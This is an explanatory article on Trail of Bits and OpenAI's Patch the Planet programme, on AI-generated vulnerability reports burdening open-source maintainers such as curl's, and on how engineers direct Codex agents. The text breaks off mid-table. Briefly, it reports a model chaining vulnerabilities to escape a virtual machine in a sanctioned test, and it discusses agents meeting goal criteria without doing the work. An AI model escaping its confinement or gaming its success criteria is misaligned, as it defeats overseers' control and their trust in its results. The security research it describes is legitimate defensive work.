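# Benjamin Samuels on Patch the Planet and the split over LLMs in open source

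## The interview, the people and the terms

"The Two Wolves" is a podcast interview about AI and open-source software, which is software whose licence lets anyone read, use, change and pass on its code. The technology site Hackaday published it on 2 September 2026 as episode 880 of *FLOSS Weekly*, and the podcast service Mofibo lists its length as an hour and six minutes. The host, Jonathan Bennett, talks with Benjamin Samuels of the security firm Trail of Bits, mainly about Patch the Planet, a programme that the firm started with OpenAI in June 2026 to find bugs in open-source projects and write fixes.

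In the show notes for *FLOSS Weekly Episode 880*, Bennett (2026) asks what "unexpected dichotomy" drives the polarized response to LLMs, the large language models that write text and code, and what will become of open source as AI spreads. The polarization was already visible. That spring, the founder of rsync, a file-copying tool, had returned to the project and patched real security bugs with AI help, and the quarrel that followed took up much of *Harshing rsync's Vibe* (2026), an episode of the Linux podcast LINUX Unplugged. This account of the interview relies on the show's published description, which gives the questions without Samuels's answers, so the explanations and forecasts in later sections come from the other people named with them.

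### Samuels, his firm and the show

Trail of Bits lists Samuels among its leaders as Engineering Director, Blockchain, and *All Authors*, the index of the firm's blog, lists 11 posts by him. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The programs that run on it, called smart contracts, often control money directly, so a thief who finds a bug in one may be able to take the money at once. In 2018, Trail of Bits released two tools for checking smart contracts, Slither and Echidna. Echidna is a fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs and looks for those that make it fail. So people in Samuels's field were using automated tools to find bugs well before LLMs were any good at it.

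Three people founded Trail of Bits in 2012. Its clients, in defence, technology, finance and blockchain, pay it mainly for security reviews. Engineers agree with the client on what to examine, read the code, explain each flaw with its cause and a way to fix it, and later check the repairs. The firm also builds custom security tools and does contract research, some of it over several years for DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. It publishes most of its review reports, and its stated rule is that a person reproduces every finding before a client sees it. That rule is relevant to the dispute over AI because maintainers complain most about reports that nobody has checked.

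The firm did not come to AI through OpenAI. In 2025 it won second place and $3 million in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. Its entry, Buttercup, combines LLMs with older tools such as fuzzers, as Michael Brown, one of its engineers, explained on the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). The firm had also been sending fixes to other people's projects for years. Trail of Bits' *Celebrating our 2023 open-source contributions* (2024) counts more than 450 changes by its staff that outside projects accepted that year.

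Samuels knows the work, but he is also an interested party. His employer sells security reviews, and its partner sells the models that the programme showcases. Selected maintainers get six months of ChatGPT Pro, a paid OpenAI subscription, for free. The day after the launch, Dan Guido, the firm's chief executive, presented Patch the Planet in a sponsored interview, Risky Bulletin's *Sponsored* (2026). None of this makes the firm's figures wrong, but most of the published figures on the programme come from the firm.

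*FLOSS Weekly* (free, libre and open-source software) comes out on Wednesdays. It used to belong to the podcast network TWiT, where Doc Searls hosted it, and TWiT's page for the show now directs listeners to Hackaday. Bennett already had some background in the subject from writing Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, a column about software flaws and attacks. In the weeks around the Samuels episode, according to Hackaday's *FLOSS Weekly* page, he talked with people who write Rust for small devices, work on privacy tools, automate software updates or helped get real-time features into Linux. These guests suggest an audience of people who write or run open-source software, many of whom will have received or sent an AI-written bug report.

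### How an open-source project runs

Most projects keep their code and the history of every change on a public site such as GitHub. Anyone can open an issue, which is an entry in the project's public tracker that describes a bug or requests a feature. Anyone can also copy the code, change the copy and propose the change to the project as a pull request. Only the project's maintainers can merge a pull request (accept it into the project) or refuse it. They also review changes, fix bugs and publish releases. A small project may have a single maintainer who works unpaid in the evenings. The Linux kernel has hundreds, each responsible for part of the code, and many are paid by companies that rely on the kernel.

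A contributor who cannot accept a refusal has one remedy, which is to fork the project by copying it and developing the copy separately. The licence guarantees the right to do this. In practice, that right restrains maintainers less than it might seem to, because a fork needs its own maintainers, and maintainers are scarce.

Accepting a pull request has always taken more work than sending one. A pull request can take the sender five minutes, but the maintainer who merges it has to understand it first and then maintain it for years, including any bugs it introduces. When writing a plausible change took skill and an afternoon, that effort limited how many people sent. LLMs have removed most of it. In apenwarr.ca's *Open source in the agentic era* (2026), a speaker describes people with no coding experience sending patches they do not understand to maintainers who already have a hundred such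 patches waiting.

Companies depend on these projects because reusing code is easy and free. A programmer who needs to read image files or compress data takes a ready-made package from a public repository, such as npm for JavaScript, and that package pulls in others. The company receives no invoice and signs no contract, and nobody there has to learn who wrote the code. Each company also benefits if another pays for the upkeep, so they all have good reason to wait.

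Vlad Miricioiu has tried to change this through the Open Source Pledge, which asks companies to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for every developer they employ. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), he says it has raised $7.2 million over about two years. At the pledge's rate, that would cover 3,600 developers for one year, which is the staff of one large software company. He also had trouble working out whom to pay, which more money would not solve. When willing companies asked him, he scanned their software, but the resulting lists were incomplete because some packages contain other people's code in compiled form, already translated into machine instructions, and no manifest (the file in which a program lists its components) records it.

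Funds that focus on security give larger sums. Alpha-Omega has passed $20 million in grants, and Michael Winser discussed the milestone in the July episode of OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He also called the economics of the package repositories, where nearly everyone gets the code, unsustainable. He wants maintainers to have AI tools; at present, AI mostly creates extra work for them.

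### One bug, from discovery to release

The following example of an invented but ordinary bug illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose a small library opens image files for browsers, phones and photo programs. Each file begins with the picture's width and height in pixels. A pixel takes four bytes, so the library multiplies width by height by four and reserves that much memory. But it does the multiplication in 32 bits, which can't hold a number above 4,294,967,295. A larger result wraps around like a car's odometer, leaving only the remainder after division by 2³².

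Now someone makes a file with a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385:

65,536 × 16,385 × 4 = 4,295,229,440 = 2³² + 262,144

The picture needs more than four billion bytes, but the library reserves only 262,144. As the library copies the picture in, the excess overwrites whatever else the program was keeping in the neighbouring memory. Usually the program crashes. But if an attacker chooses the excess bytes carefully, the program may instead carry out the attacker's instructions. A bug that an attacker can use to do harm is called a vulnerability. The danger also depends on how the library is used, and the same mistake would be close to harmless in a game that only opens its own artwork.

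There are two usual ways to find this bug. A person or an LLM can read the code and notice that the multiplication may overflow. Or someone can fuzz the library, which requires a fuzzing harness, a small program that passes each generated input to the code under test, here the function that opens images. Fuzzing produces a file that causes a crash, but reading produces only an argument, which may be wrong. For example, another part of the library might reject every image more than 10,000 pixels wide before the multiplication takes place. The report would then be a false positive, a reported bug that isn't real. Careful people produce false positives too. "AI slop" is a harsher term, and means plausible but worthless AI-generated reports or code that the sender never checked. A maintainer may need an hour to discover that such a submission is worthless.

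If the bug is real, the finder should keep it out of the public tracker, because attackers read it too. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the project privately and gives it time to fix the bug, often 90 days, before publishing the details. A good report includes a reproducer, in this case the image file that triggers the crash. In a comment that Trail of Bits published, one maintainer who took part in Patch the Planet praised its reports for their "correct reproducer, clear explanation, accurate impact".

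The next step is triage, which means deciding which reports are real, how serious they are and what to fix first. The maintainer opens the file, sees the crash and asks who could send such a file to a user. For a browser, any website could, so the bug goes to the top of the list. LLMs have often done badly at this step. Another of the programme's maintainers wrote that the AI-generated reports the project receives from elsewhere are typically right that a bug exists but nearly always wrong about the project's security model, meaning its assumptions about what an attacker can control. The firm selected these comments for its own page, so they are weak evidence of how satisfied maintainers are in general. They are better evidence of what maintainers want from a report.

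The repair may take two lines, which do the multiplication in 64 bits and reject absurd dimensions. A careful maintainer adds the malicious file to the project's tests, so nobody can bring the bug back without noticing, and asks a colleague to review the change. Then the maintainer merges the change into the main branch, from which future versions come.

At this point no user is safer, because users run releases. The maintainers still have to publish a new version. If they support older versions, they also have to carry the fix over to each of them, a step called backporting that is easy to forget. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's search for fixes that are on a project's main branch but missing from a released version. Such a gap can be worse than an undiscovered bug, since the public fix shows an attacker where to look. After the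 release, every company that uses the library has to install the new version, including those that unknowingly have the library in compiled form inside another package.

Discovery is the first of perhaps eight steps, and the maintainer does most of the others. Patch the Planet's own running totals in early November were 2,055 issues found and 472 patches merged, which gives a rough sense of the proportions.

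### What AI could do by September 2026, and by December

Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* dates a big leap in AI models' coding ability to the late autumn of 2025. One earlier sign came in October 2025, when, as the programmer Simon Willison reported, the data-transfer tool curl gained 22 bug fixes from a list that Joshua Rogers had compiled with AI-assisted tools. For most projects the change came later. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the flood of AI reports as mainly slop at first, with a marked improvement a few months into 2026. By the time Bennett and Samuels talked, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the OpenAI security model with which Patch the Planet began, had built a complete fuzzing campaign for the compression library zlib in a day, a job that used to take skilled researchers weeks. By early November Trail of Bits had also set the newer GPT-5.6-Cyber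 to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to confine whatever runs inside it. The model got out three times, the last time by finding three previously unknown vulnerabilities by itself and chaining them into a working attack. The firm had by then released add-ons that let engineers use AI agents both to write a patch and to check that it has broken nothing else. Security reports that maintainers once received weekly were arriving every few hours, according to DWeb (2026), a community that held an online meeting on the problem on 2 December. Isaac Schlueter, who created npm, told that meeting that the cost of producing code had fallen to practically nothing, while DWeb (2026) afterwards quoted the remark that the cost of reviewing and integrating it "has certainly not dropped at all".

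## Why AI bug reports burden open-source maintainers

Complaints about AI bug reports cover two problems that people often confuse. Maintainers spend time checking false reports, and when a flood of reports is accurate, they don't have enough time to fix the bugs. Opponents of AI still tell Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development, to ignore the slop. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that made-up reports had practically disappeared by the spring of 2026. He now gets a great many accurate ones, which he finds much harder to deal with.

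As a hypothetical example, suppose a project gets 40 reports a month, each takes two hours to check, and 10% are real. Maintainers would spend 80 hours checking to find four real bugs, or 20 hours per bug. If each fix takes six hours, fixing all four would take another 24 hours.

Now suppose the project gets 100 reports and 80% are real. Checking them takes 200 hours, which is only 2.5 hours per real bug, but fixing the 80 bugs takes another 480 hours. The total is 680 hours a month, or full-time work for more than four people.

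A filter that stopped every false report would save the project 72 of its 104 hours in the first case and 40 of its 680 hours in the second. Banning bad reporters or ending cash rewards can therefore cut much of the work created by false reports, but very little of the work created by true ones. A project overwhelmed by true reports needs more people, patches that arrive ready to merge, or a willingness to leave some bugs unfixed.

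### curl in 2025: mostly false reports

In April 2019, curl began paying bounties for vulnerability reports submitted through the HackerOne platform. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the program brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities over nearly seven years for a little over $100,000. That is cheap by the standards of security work, and Stenberg considered the program a success for most of that time.

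By mid-2025 Stenberg was having doubts. The curl project was getting about two reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) classed about a fifth of them as AI slop and only about 5% as genuine vulnerabilities, so most of the failed reports weren't recognisably written by AI. He called some of these "human slop", though he often suspected that they involved AI too.

Each report took three or four of the seven people on the security team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in twenty identified a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours to find each one, although some of the other reports presumably led to ordinary bug fixes. Stenberg works on curl full time and could manage after losing an afternoon to a bad report, but some of his colleagues had perhaps three hours a week for the project, and one bad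 report could use up all of that time.

Penalties had little effect. HackerOne lowers the reputation score of people whose reports a project rejects, but a newcomer can open another account. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that he would immediately ban anyone who sent slop and, as Willison recounts, added that he would charge them for the wasted time if he could. He also considered a refundable fee for submitting a report, but thought it hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, still counted twelve HackerOne submissions in one week that December, none of them a confirmed vulnerability.

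That same autumn, curl also received some excellent reports from people who used AI. In September, Joshua Rogers sent the list mentioned earlier, with over two hundred suspected problems that he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings". He was surprised so much was left to find, because curl already used several conventional analysers and had been fuzzed for years. Those analysers missed problems partly because they have to build the program first, and nobody can build curl with every combination of options and operating systems. ZeroPath reads all the source code without building it, and also compares the code with its comments. In one case, a caller could leave out a certain value according to the comment, but the code would have crashed without it. The team corrected the comment.

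Rogers sent two more lists, and a security firm called Aisle sent its own. By the time the team had worked through everything, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, counted 809 suspected issues, of which curl had confirmed and fixed about 15%. Stenberg was still delighted, apparently because each entry took so little time to check. He and one colleague did most of the work on Rogers's first list in a couple of days. If they each put in two ten-hour days, they spent about twelve minutes per entry, whereas a bounty report took hours. Few of the entries were complete nonsense, and many described real but minor flaws that the team didn't think worth fixing.

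Rogers's lists didn't stop the slop, and curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, "in order not to drown", as Stenberg put it in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. Rogers supported the decision. The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Within a month the flood had largely stopped, but Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, couldn't tell whether ending the bounty or moving to GitHub was responsible. GitHub suited the team badly, for example because it sent the full text of each confidential report by ordinary email. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, without the rewards.

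Ending the bounty didn't keep the volume of reports down for long, but the slop did not return. It is hard to judge how much that change contributed to the better quality, because the models improved in the same months and OpenSSF says that reports have improved at open-source projects and companies in general.

### curl in 2026: mostly true reports

By April, curl was getting about twice as many reports as in 2025, though it offered no reward. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly above the 2024 level, before the worst of the slop. Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs, which Stenberg (2026) later put at about 43% of reports for most of the year in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. By these figures, nearly six in ten reports described a real vulnerability or bug.

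The confirmation rate had only returned to normal, so the extra work came from the number of reports. In late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day. On one Thursday that month, a public holiday, 18 arrived in 24 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, noted that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier.

Besides patching each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg has to work out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory (a public notice that explains the problem to users) and keep in touch with the finder throughout. He already worked about 50 hours a week. He wrote that in May almost all his time was going to security reports, his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was worried about his teammates.

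In April he guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by June he projected more than 70, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. An engineer from Trail of Bits had just spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a vulnerability. The release later that month fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 for the year, nearly as many as the bounty had brought in over its whole life.

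The team then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, had announced the break two weeks ahead. The maintainers reviewed waiting pull requests, worked on neglected parts of the code and took time off. Everyone expected a month's backlog to arrive in August, but only seven reports came in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, reported with some relief. Perhaps the people running the scans had moved on to other projects, since Stenberg saw no slowdown on the other security teams he belongs to. By early September, curl had an extensive queue again, most of it from Aisle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

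The most detailed picture of the reports in late 2026 comes from a service that curl joined voluntarily. Anthropic's OSS Scanner checks important open-source projects for vulnerabilities, and on 5 November it sent curl 45 at once. The maintainers went through them all:

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
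| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one proposed a patch that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 findings were real problems, a far higher rate than any curl saw in 2025, though most were unimportant. Stenberg remarks that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, often through sequences of options that nobody would use in practice. The scanner had labeled all 45 as vulnerabilities, and the team agreed on about one in nine. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

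By then the project had also changed where people report vulnerabilities. Since 26 October it has asked for those of low and medium severity to be filed in the public tracker, and it keeps only the serious ones private. This means giving up coordinated disclosure for minor flaws. Stenberg admits that attackers gain some time, but he hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. The team also now treats many far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

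### Reports to other projects

curl is unusually well documented because Stenberg writes about it every week, and it is also unusually popular with people who look for bugs. But it isn't an exception. When he asked on the social network Mastodon in April, people from 27 other projects told him that they saw the same trend, among them Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and Wireshark. He called the poll unscientific, and projects with nothing to complain about had little reason to answer.

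Metabase, a company that makes an open-source data analysis tool, is one of the few projects that publish counts of security reports. It used to receive about ten a month, most of them trivial or wrong, according to Al-Sakran (2026) in *Welcome to the strip mining era of open source security*. From early 2026 it got about ten a week, many of them legitimate, according to daily.dev's summary of the article. daily.dev describes this as roughly ten times the historical rate, but going from ten a month to ten a week is a little over a fourfold increase, which is close to curl's.

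Across open source as a whole, GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026 and made more than 6,000 decisions on advisories a month that spring, according to OpenUK, a British industry body. Companies that sell security tools report larger numbers. Anthropic, for instance, estimated that its tools had found 6,202 serious issues across more than a thousand projects. OpenUK warns that such figures are largely self-reported and not directly comparable. Another reason for caution is that curl's maintainers downgraded most of what the scanner had flagged as vulnerabilities.

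OpenSSF's guide of May 2026 draws on the experience of maintainers at many projects, though it gives no counts. It notes the improvement in quality and says AI tools are good enough to speed up security work at projects that are short of people. Most of its complaints apply to reports of real bugs. A dozen people with similar tools find a bug at around the same time, and the maintainer has to recognise that all twelve reports describe the same bug. The tools exaggerate severity because they lack information about how people use the software. Finders send long lists without fixes, though each report takes a developer one to eight hours to evaluate. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives a similar estimate of two to eight hours and describes projects that received hundreds of reports at once.

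### When a contribution costs more than it brings

Nadia Eghbal, who wrote *Working in Public*, a book about how open source operates, calls this sort of contribution "extractive". In a passage that Willison quotes, she defines it as one that takes more work to review and merge than it is worth to the project's producers. Her example is a pull request too unwieldy to be worth reviewing, even if its code is good.

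Slop is clearly extractive, since it takes hours of a maintainer's time and gives nothing back. An accurate report of a trivial bug can be extractive too. A maintainer might spend two hours confirming that an absurd combination of options crashes a program, then six hours fixing it, even though no user would ever have tried that combination. The program would be slightly better, but the maintainer would have lost a working day. Stenberg seems to be weighing the findings of Anthropic's scanner in a similar way. He is glad to have bugs reported, but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

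Eghbal's definition counts only the benefit to producers, but fixing a security bug mostly benefits users and helps the maintainer only indirectly. That indirect benefit is large for Stenberg, who feels responsible for curl's users, wants to protect the project's reputation, and sells support to companies that expect secure releases. Someone who put a hobby project online with no promises could reasonably regard an equally accurate report as a demand for free labour.

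Finders can reduce maintainers' work by doing more of it themselves. OpenSSF asks them to include a reproducer, a proposed patch and a test that would catch the bug if it came back with each report, and says that "Fixes are more important than findings." Aisle comes close to that standard. Its reports have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found, and its employees have written several dozen of the changes that curl merged. Although Aisle has probably made more work for curl than anyone else, Stenberg has only praise for it. Patch the Planet also promises maintainers fixes with its findings.

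### Scanning that nobody asked for

Many maintainers object that they never agreed to AI scans or the reports that follow. They can decline the reports, and OpenSSF calls it perfectly legitimate for volunteers to refuse AI-generated code and security analysis. But projects can't stop anyone from scanning their public code, and a scan costs only the model's usage fees. Al-Sakran's phrase "strip mining" refers to this cheap bulk searching.

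Declining a report doesn't always end the matter, either. Published vulnerabilities get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and companies' scanning tools flag any software with an unfixed entry. curl issues the numbers for its own vulnerabilities, but a finder can appeal when it refuses. The team once refused a number for a flaw that could do harm only if an application used a strange host name beginning with a dot, a matching wildcard entry existed, and an attacker ran an impostor server there. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) says that MITRE, which runs the catalogue, asked for the team's reasons again in May and returned to the case in June. He says curl can't simply dismiss all low-severity vulnerabilities, because if it won't number a real one, somebody else will.

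The usual reply to the objection is that attackers can scan the same code with much the same models, and they don't report what they find. Refusing to hear about a bug also doesn't remove it. Stenberg takes this view, and argues that a project that doesn't scan its own code gives attackers the chance to find its bugs first.

The duplicate reports that annoy maintainers are good evidence for this. If several strangers with ordinary tools find the same bug within days of one another, an attacker with those tools probably can too. curl's worst bug of the year is further evidence. On 15 September, an Anthropic employee used the OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could, in principle, let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely because so many details would have to be right. Still, it was curl's first high-severity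 vulnerability since 2023, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks to ship the fix. Nobody at curl had requested that scan. The project signed up for the scanner in late October, and the scan it requested found at most 45 minor problems.

The reply is much weaker for those minor problems. Attackers won't bother with most of them, and users would be no worse off if maintainers never heard of them. But someone has to triage the reports to find out which problems are minor, and AI tools are still poor at telling them from serious ones.

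The danger from attackers also does not settle who should do the work. It gives everyone who uses curl a reason to want the bugs fixed, and Stenberg estimates that curl has thirty billion installations, many of them in commercial products. He has asked the companies behind those products to pay for more developers. The July pause was a small test of how worried they were, because a support contract was then the only way to get a vulnerability in curl handled. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that no new customers signed up.

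## How Patch the Planet finds and fixes bugs

Patch the Planet gives projects some of the labour that curl's corporate users declined to buy. An engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week searching a project's code for bugs with OpenAI's models, checking the results and writing fixes. Trail of Bits argues in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that the harder work is confirming them, rating their severity correctly, writing patches the maintainer will accept and arranging disclosure.

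OpenAI supplies the models and Codex, its coding agent, which lets a model read and change code and run commands for hours with little supervision. Participating projects also get credits for using the models in their own work and, on certain conditions, access to Codex Security, a version for security work. Trail of Bits supplies most of the people. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits committed its entire security research organisation to the initial effort. The other partners are HackerOne, the platform curl uses for its reports, and Calif, a security research firm whose staff had used Codex to find flaws in the FreeBSD operating system. OpenAI says the two help with triage, disclosure and extra bug hunting. It doesn't say which partner does what, but HackerOne's normal business is triage and disclosure, and Calif's FreeBSD work was bug hunting.

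In his sponsored interview on Risky Bulletin, Dan Guido said the engineers spend just as much time on changes to projects' architecture, how they develop software and foundations that would make open source sustainable as they do on fixing bugs. Bennett's notes for the Samuels interview describe the programme more narrowly, as help with "the fallout from AI coding and vulnerability research".

### One engagement, step by step

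Maintainers apply through a short web form, and Trail of Bits picks projects that a lot of other software depends on. At first, it also approached maintainers. More than 30 projects had joined by the end of the first week, and others were on a waiting list.

The engineer and the maintainers then discuss what the project needs. Some projects want patches, while others would rather have help checking existing reports or improving their automated tests. The maintainers explain what earlier audits covered and which parts of the code nobody has looked at for years. They can also set limits, as the maintainers of the Go programming language did when they asked Trail of Bits to send issues but no patches.

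This conversation also helps establish the project's threat model, a description of who might attack the software, what an attacker can control and what therefore counts as a vulnerability. In a threat model for the image library in the earlier example, attackers would control everything in the image file but not the settings of the program that opens it. A crash that happens only with unusual settings would then be an ordinary bug.

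The search uses several methods besides fuzzing. In variant analysis, Codex takes a vulnerability that a project fixed years ago and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. In differential testing, it gives the same input to two programs that implement the same standard. If they respond differently, at least one may be wrong. Differential testing used to take weeks or months because someone had to write code to connect each program to a common test. Codex now writes that code in days. The method turned up a flaw in pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, and several in how different libraries read the certificates that identify websites.

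An engineer reproduces each promising result, compares it with the project's documentation, removes duplicates and corrects the severity. Without guidance, models rate everything as critical, according to Trail of Bits. General-purpose filters help only to a limited extent, but documentation written for the project helps much more. pyca's description of its security rules sharply reduced false positives, so the firm advises every project to write such a document and direct AI agents to it in AGENTS.md.

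OpenAI says that Trail of Bits engineers manually reviewed every security issue before sending it, and it concedes that its models produce many false positives. Neither company said in its launch announcement how many candidates the engineers rejected. That number would show how much work the programme saves maintainers compared with receiving unreviewed output from a stranger who runs the same model.

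The engineer reports vulnerabilities through whatever private channel the project uses. Some maintainers then write the fixes themselves. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, received a group of private reports and wrote and merged eight fixes within hours, seven of them within five hours of each other. Other projects prefer the engineer to write the patch and submit it as an ordinary pull request. In either case, the maintainers decide whether to merge the patch and how to handle disclosure.

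Some of the work is meant to last beyond the engineer's week. In the code behind python.org, the Python language's website, the firm installed zizmor, its tool for checking the scripts that GitHub runs automatically for a project. The engineers fixed everything it flagged and set it to run on future changes. Other projects received new tests or fuzzing harnesses.

### How engineers set goals for Codex

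Much of the bug search relies on a Codex feature called /goal. An engineer gives the agent an objective and a success condition, and the agent works until it meets the condition. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes three habits that the company's engineers developed independently during the first weeks.

An engineer gives Codex the threat model and a rough sentence about the kind of bug wanted, and Codex writes the goal as criteria it can test. The engineer then asks Codex to find ways an agent could meet the criteria without doing the work, and to rewrite the criteria to rule those out. Codex still tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it, so the firm built a tool, aicov, that records which lines the agent has read.

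The second habit is to describe the desired result in detail and say little about the method. In one goal, for a library that controls clusters of computers, the engineers asked for exactly one unreported critical flaw that a remote attacker could use against a normal installation. They excluded flaws that required the attacker to already have a password or control the user's machine. The agent had to search for duplicates and produce a harmless demonstration before it could stop. If engineers want fuzzing, they write "use fuzzing" and let Codex choose the harness.

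Engineers have to judge how precisely to describe the result they want. Codex found nothing when they gave it the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, but it found many when they cut the description to one sentence about the general type of bug. The firm reported nine of these, and by late July the projects had merged fixes for three. Telling the agent only to find bugs in a project was too vague, because it couldn't tell when it had finished and kept collecting trivial ones.

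Engineers also tell Codex to keep looking after it concludes that there are no bugs. This makes sense for heavily audited code, where the first pass often finds nothing. But if only finding a bug counts as success, the agent is under pressure to report one, even though the code may not contain the kind requested. The required working demonstration and the engineer's review guard against false reports.

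Their third habit is to give each agent a single outcome. Agents that engineers told both to find bugs and to cover as much code as possible did one of these far better than the other. The clearest example of the alternative is a system that one engineer, Kevin Valerio, built for the Rust compiler, which translates programs written in the Rust language into machine instructions. It works as follows:

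1. The system downloads every issue to which Rust's maintainers have given their most urgent label.
2. It starts a separate Codex session for each issue, with one sentence about the risk.
3. The session first checks whether the old issue was really a security problem, and drops it if not.
4. Otherwise it searches for a new bug with the same cause.
5. One model judges whether the result is a genuine security risk. A second, different model looks for proof that it matters under Rust's threat model. Both have to agree.
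6. A person checks for duplicates before anything goes to the project.

This system found every Rust bug the programme submitted. Rust 1.98 fixes two of them. In one, the compiler turned a program into wrong instructions, and the other was a gap in the language's safety guarantees. Rust's maintainers had assumed that a whole team was sending the reports.

### The zlib study

The programme's most detailed case concerns zlib, the compression library. Bugs in zlib are unusually hard to find because people have reviewed its code for decades. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes how engineers told the model to look for one class of bug that is especially dangerous in compression software. They gave it strict rules for what it could report but didn't tell it how to search.

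Earlier models given such a goal usually read the source code and flag whatever looks suspicious, with mediocre results. GPT-5.5-Cyber judged that more reading would be a poor use of its budget and spent several hours building a fuzzing campaign instead. It compiled zlib with extra checks that expose memory errors, many of which would otherwise go unnoticed. It also compiled several variants of the library because the normal build omits some code. It based its starting inputs on the awkward cases in zlib's existing tests and wrote harnesses for about a dozen entry points, the functions and small programs through which data reaches the library.

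zlib already had a harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, which passes random data to the functions that handle compressed files. The model's most successful harness did something less obvious. It imitated an operating system that can't accept data as fast as zlib sends it, which put the library into valid but unusual states that the older harness had not reached. The bugs were in those states.

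The model also discarded a real crash as unreachable, because a program could trigger it only by setting up zlib in a way that almost no program would. Trail of Bits considers this restraint the most important part of the result, because weaker models tend to report every crash they cause. The firm says the agent then found, without human help, several bugs with more serious effects.

The report describes these only as "multiple findings", without giving their number or severity, because zlib had not yet fixed them. Trail of Bits promised to publish the findings and the harness after zlib released a fixed version. It estimated that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks to build the same campaign. OpenAI changed this to "at least several weeks" in its announcement. Nobody timed a person doing the job, but even if the estimate were double the true figure, the model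 would have done at least a week's skilled work in a day.

Other accounts suggest the work on zlib took more effort. OpenAI says engineers refined the prompts between repeated runs. In the article on goal-setting, Trail of Bits adds that Codex kept returning to the parts of zlib it had found first. When engineers told it to cover more code, it focused on coverage and became worse at finding bugs. They solved this by having Codex choose the five most promising areas, then starting a separate session for each and a sixth to explore the rest.

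The firm's zlib report says the expertise barrier that kept most attackers from building custom fuzzing campaigns is gone. Its article on goal-setting, written later in the summer, says good results still depend on an expert who knows where to look and what a maintainer would accept. Both could be true, because an attacker needs only one working bug and doesn't have to rate its severity, check for duplicates or write a patch that a stranger will want to maintain. If so, the models have helped with most of an attacker's work but a smaller part of a defender's.

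### What the counts measure

The launch post reported on 19 projects after one week. Trail of Bits had found "hundreds" of bugs, opened 51 public issues and counted 64 pull requests, 37 of them merged. An itemised list from Trail of Bits (2026) matches the issue and pull request numbers. The other 27 pull requests were still open, and fixes had closed 19 of the 51 issues.

Outsiders can't check the hundreds in the same way, because several projects receive reports privately and most of those reports were still confidential. Trail of Bits calls them bugs, while OpenAI called them security issues in its announcement. The number of bugs can be much larger than the number of security issues. That June, the curl team treated only one of the 22 issues from a Trail of Bits engineer as a vulnerability.

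An issue and a pull request can concern the same problem, so adding the two counts together would count some problems twice. For example, the list has separate entries for an issue about a Python release script that could report success after doing only part of its job and for the patch that fixes it. Go accounts for 18 of the 32 issues that were still open, partly because its maintainers decided not to take patches.

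Trail of Bits wrote at most 28 of the 37 merged changes. The rest include aiohttp's eight fixes and at least one by the maintainer of go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted data. The list clearly labels these nine, but the launch post includes them under the boast that "We showed up with the patches". Who wrote a fix makes no difference to users, but it matters here because the programme promises to save maintainers work.

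Trail of Bits openly says that a merged pull request doesn't necessarily fix a security problem. The largest group, ten of the 37, went to a library for arithmetic with very large numbers that other cryptographic code depends on. Most of these correct wrong results in rare cases. Whether a wrong result could help an attacker depends on the software that uses it. One of the ten adds a feature for storing certain numbers and sending them to other programs. At python.org, one merged change installed the zizmor checks. The firm thinks its best contributions may be neither bug fixes nor security fixes.

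These examples support Guido's account only a little. Most of the merged changes each fix a single fault, and only a few improve how a project works. But threat models and discussions about architecture wouldn't show up as merged pull requests, and the sample covers only one week.

By early November the programme covered 72 codebases, and Trail of Bits had sorted every issue by how far its repair had got:

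| State of the issue | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
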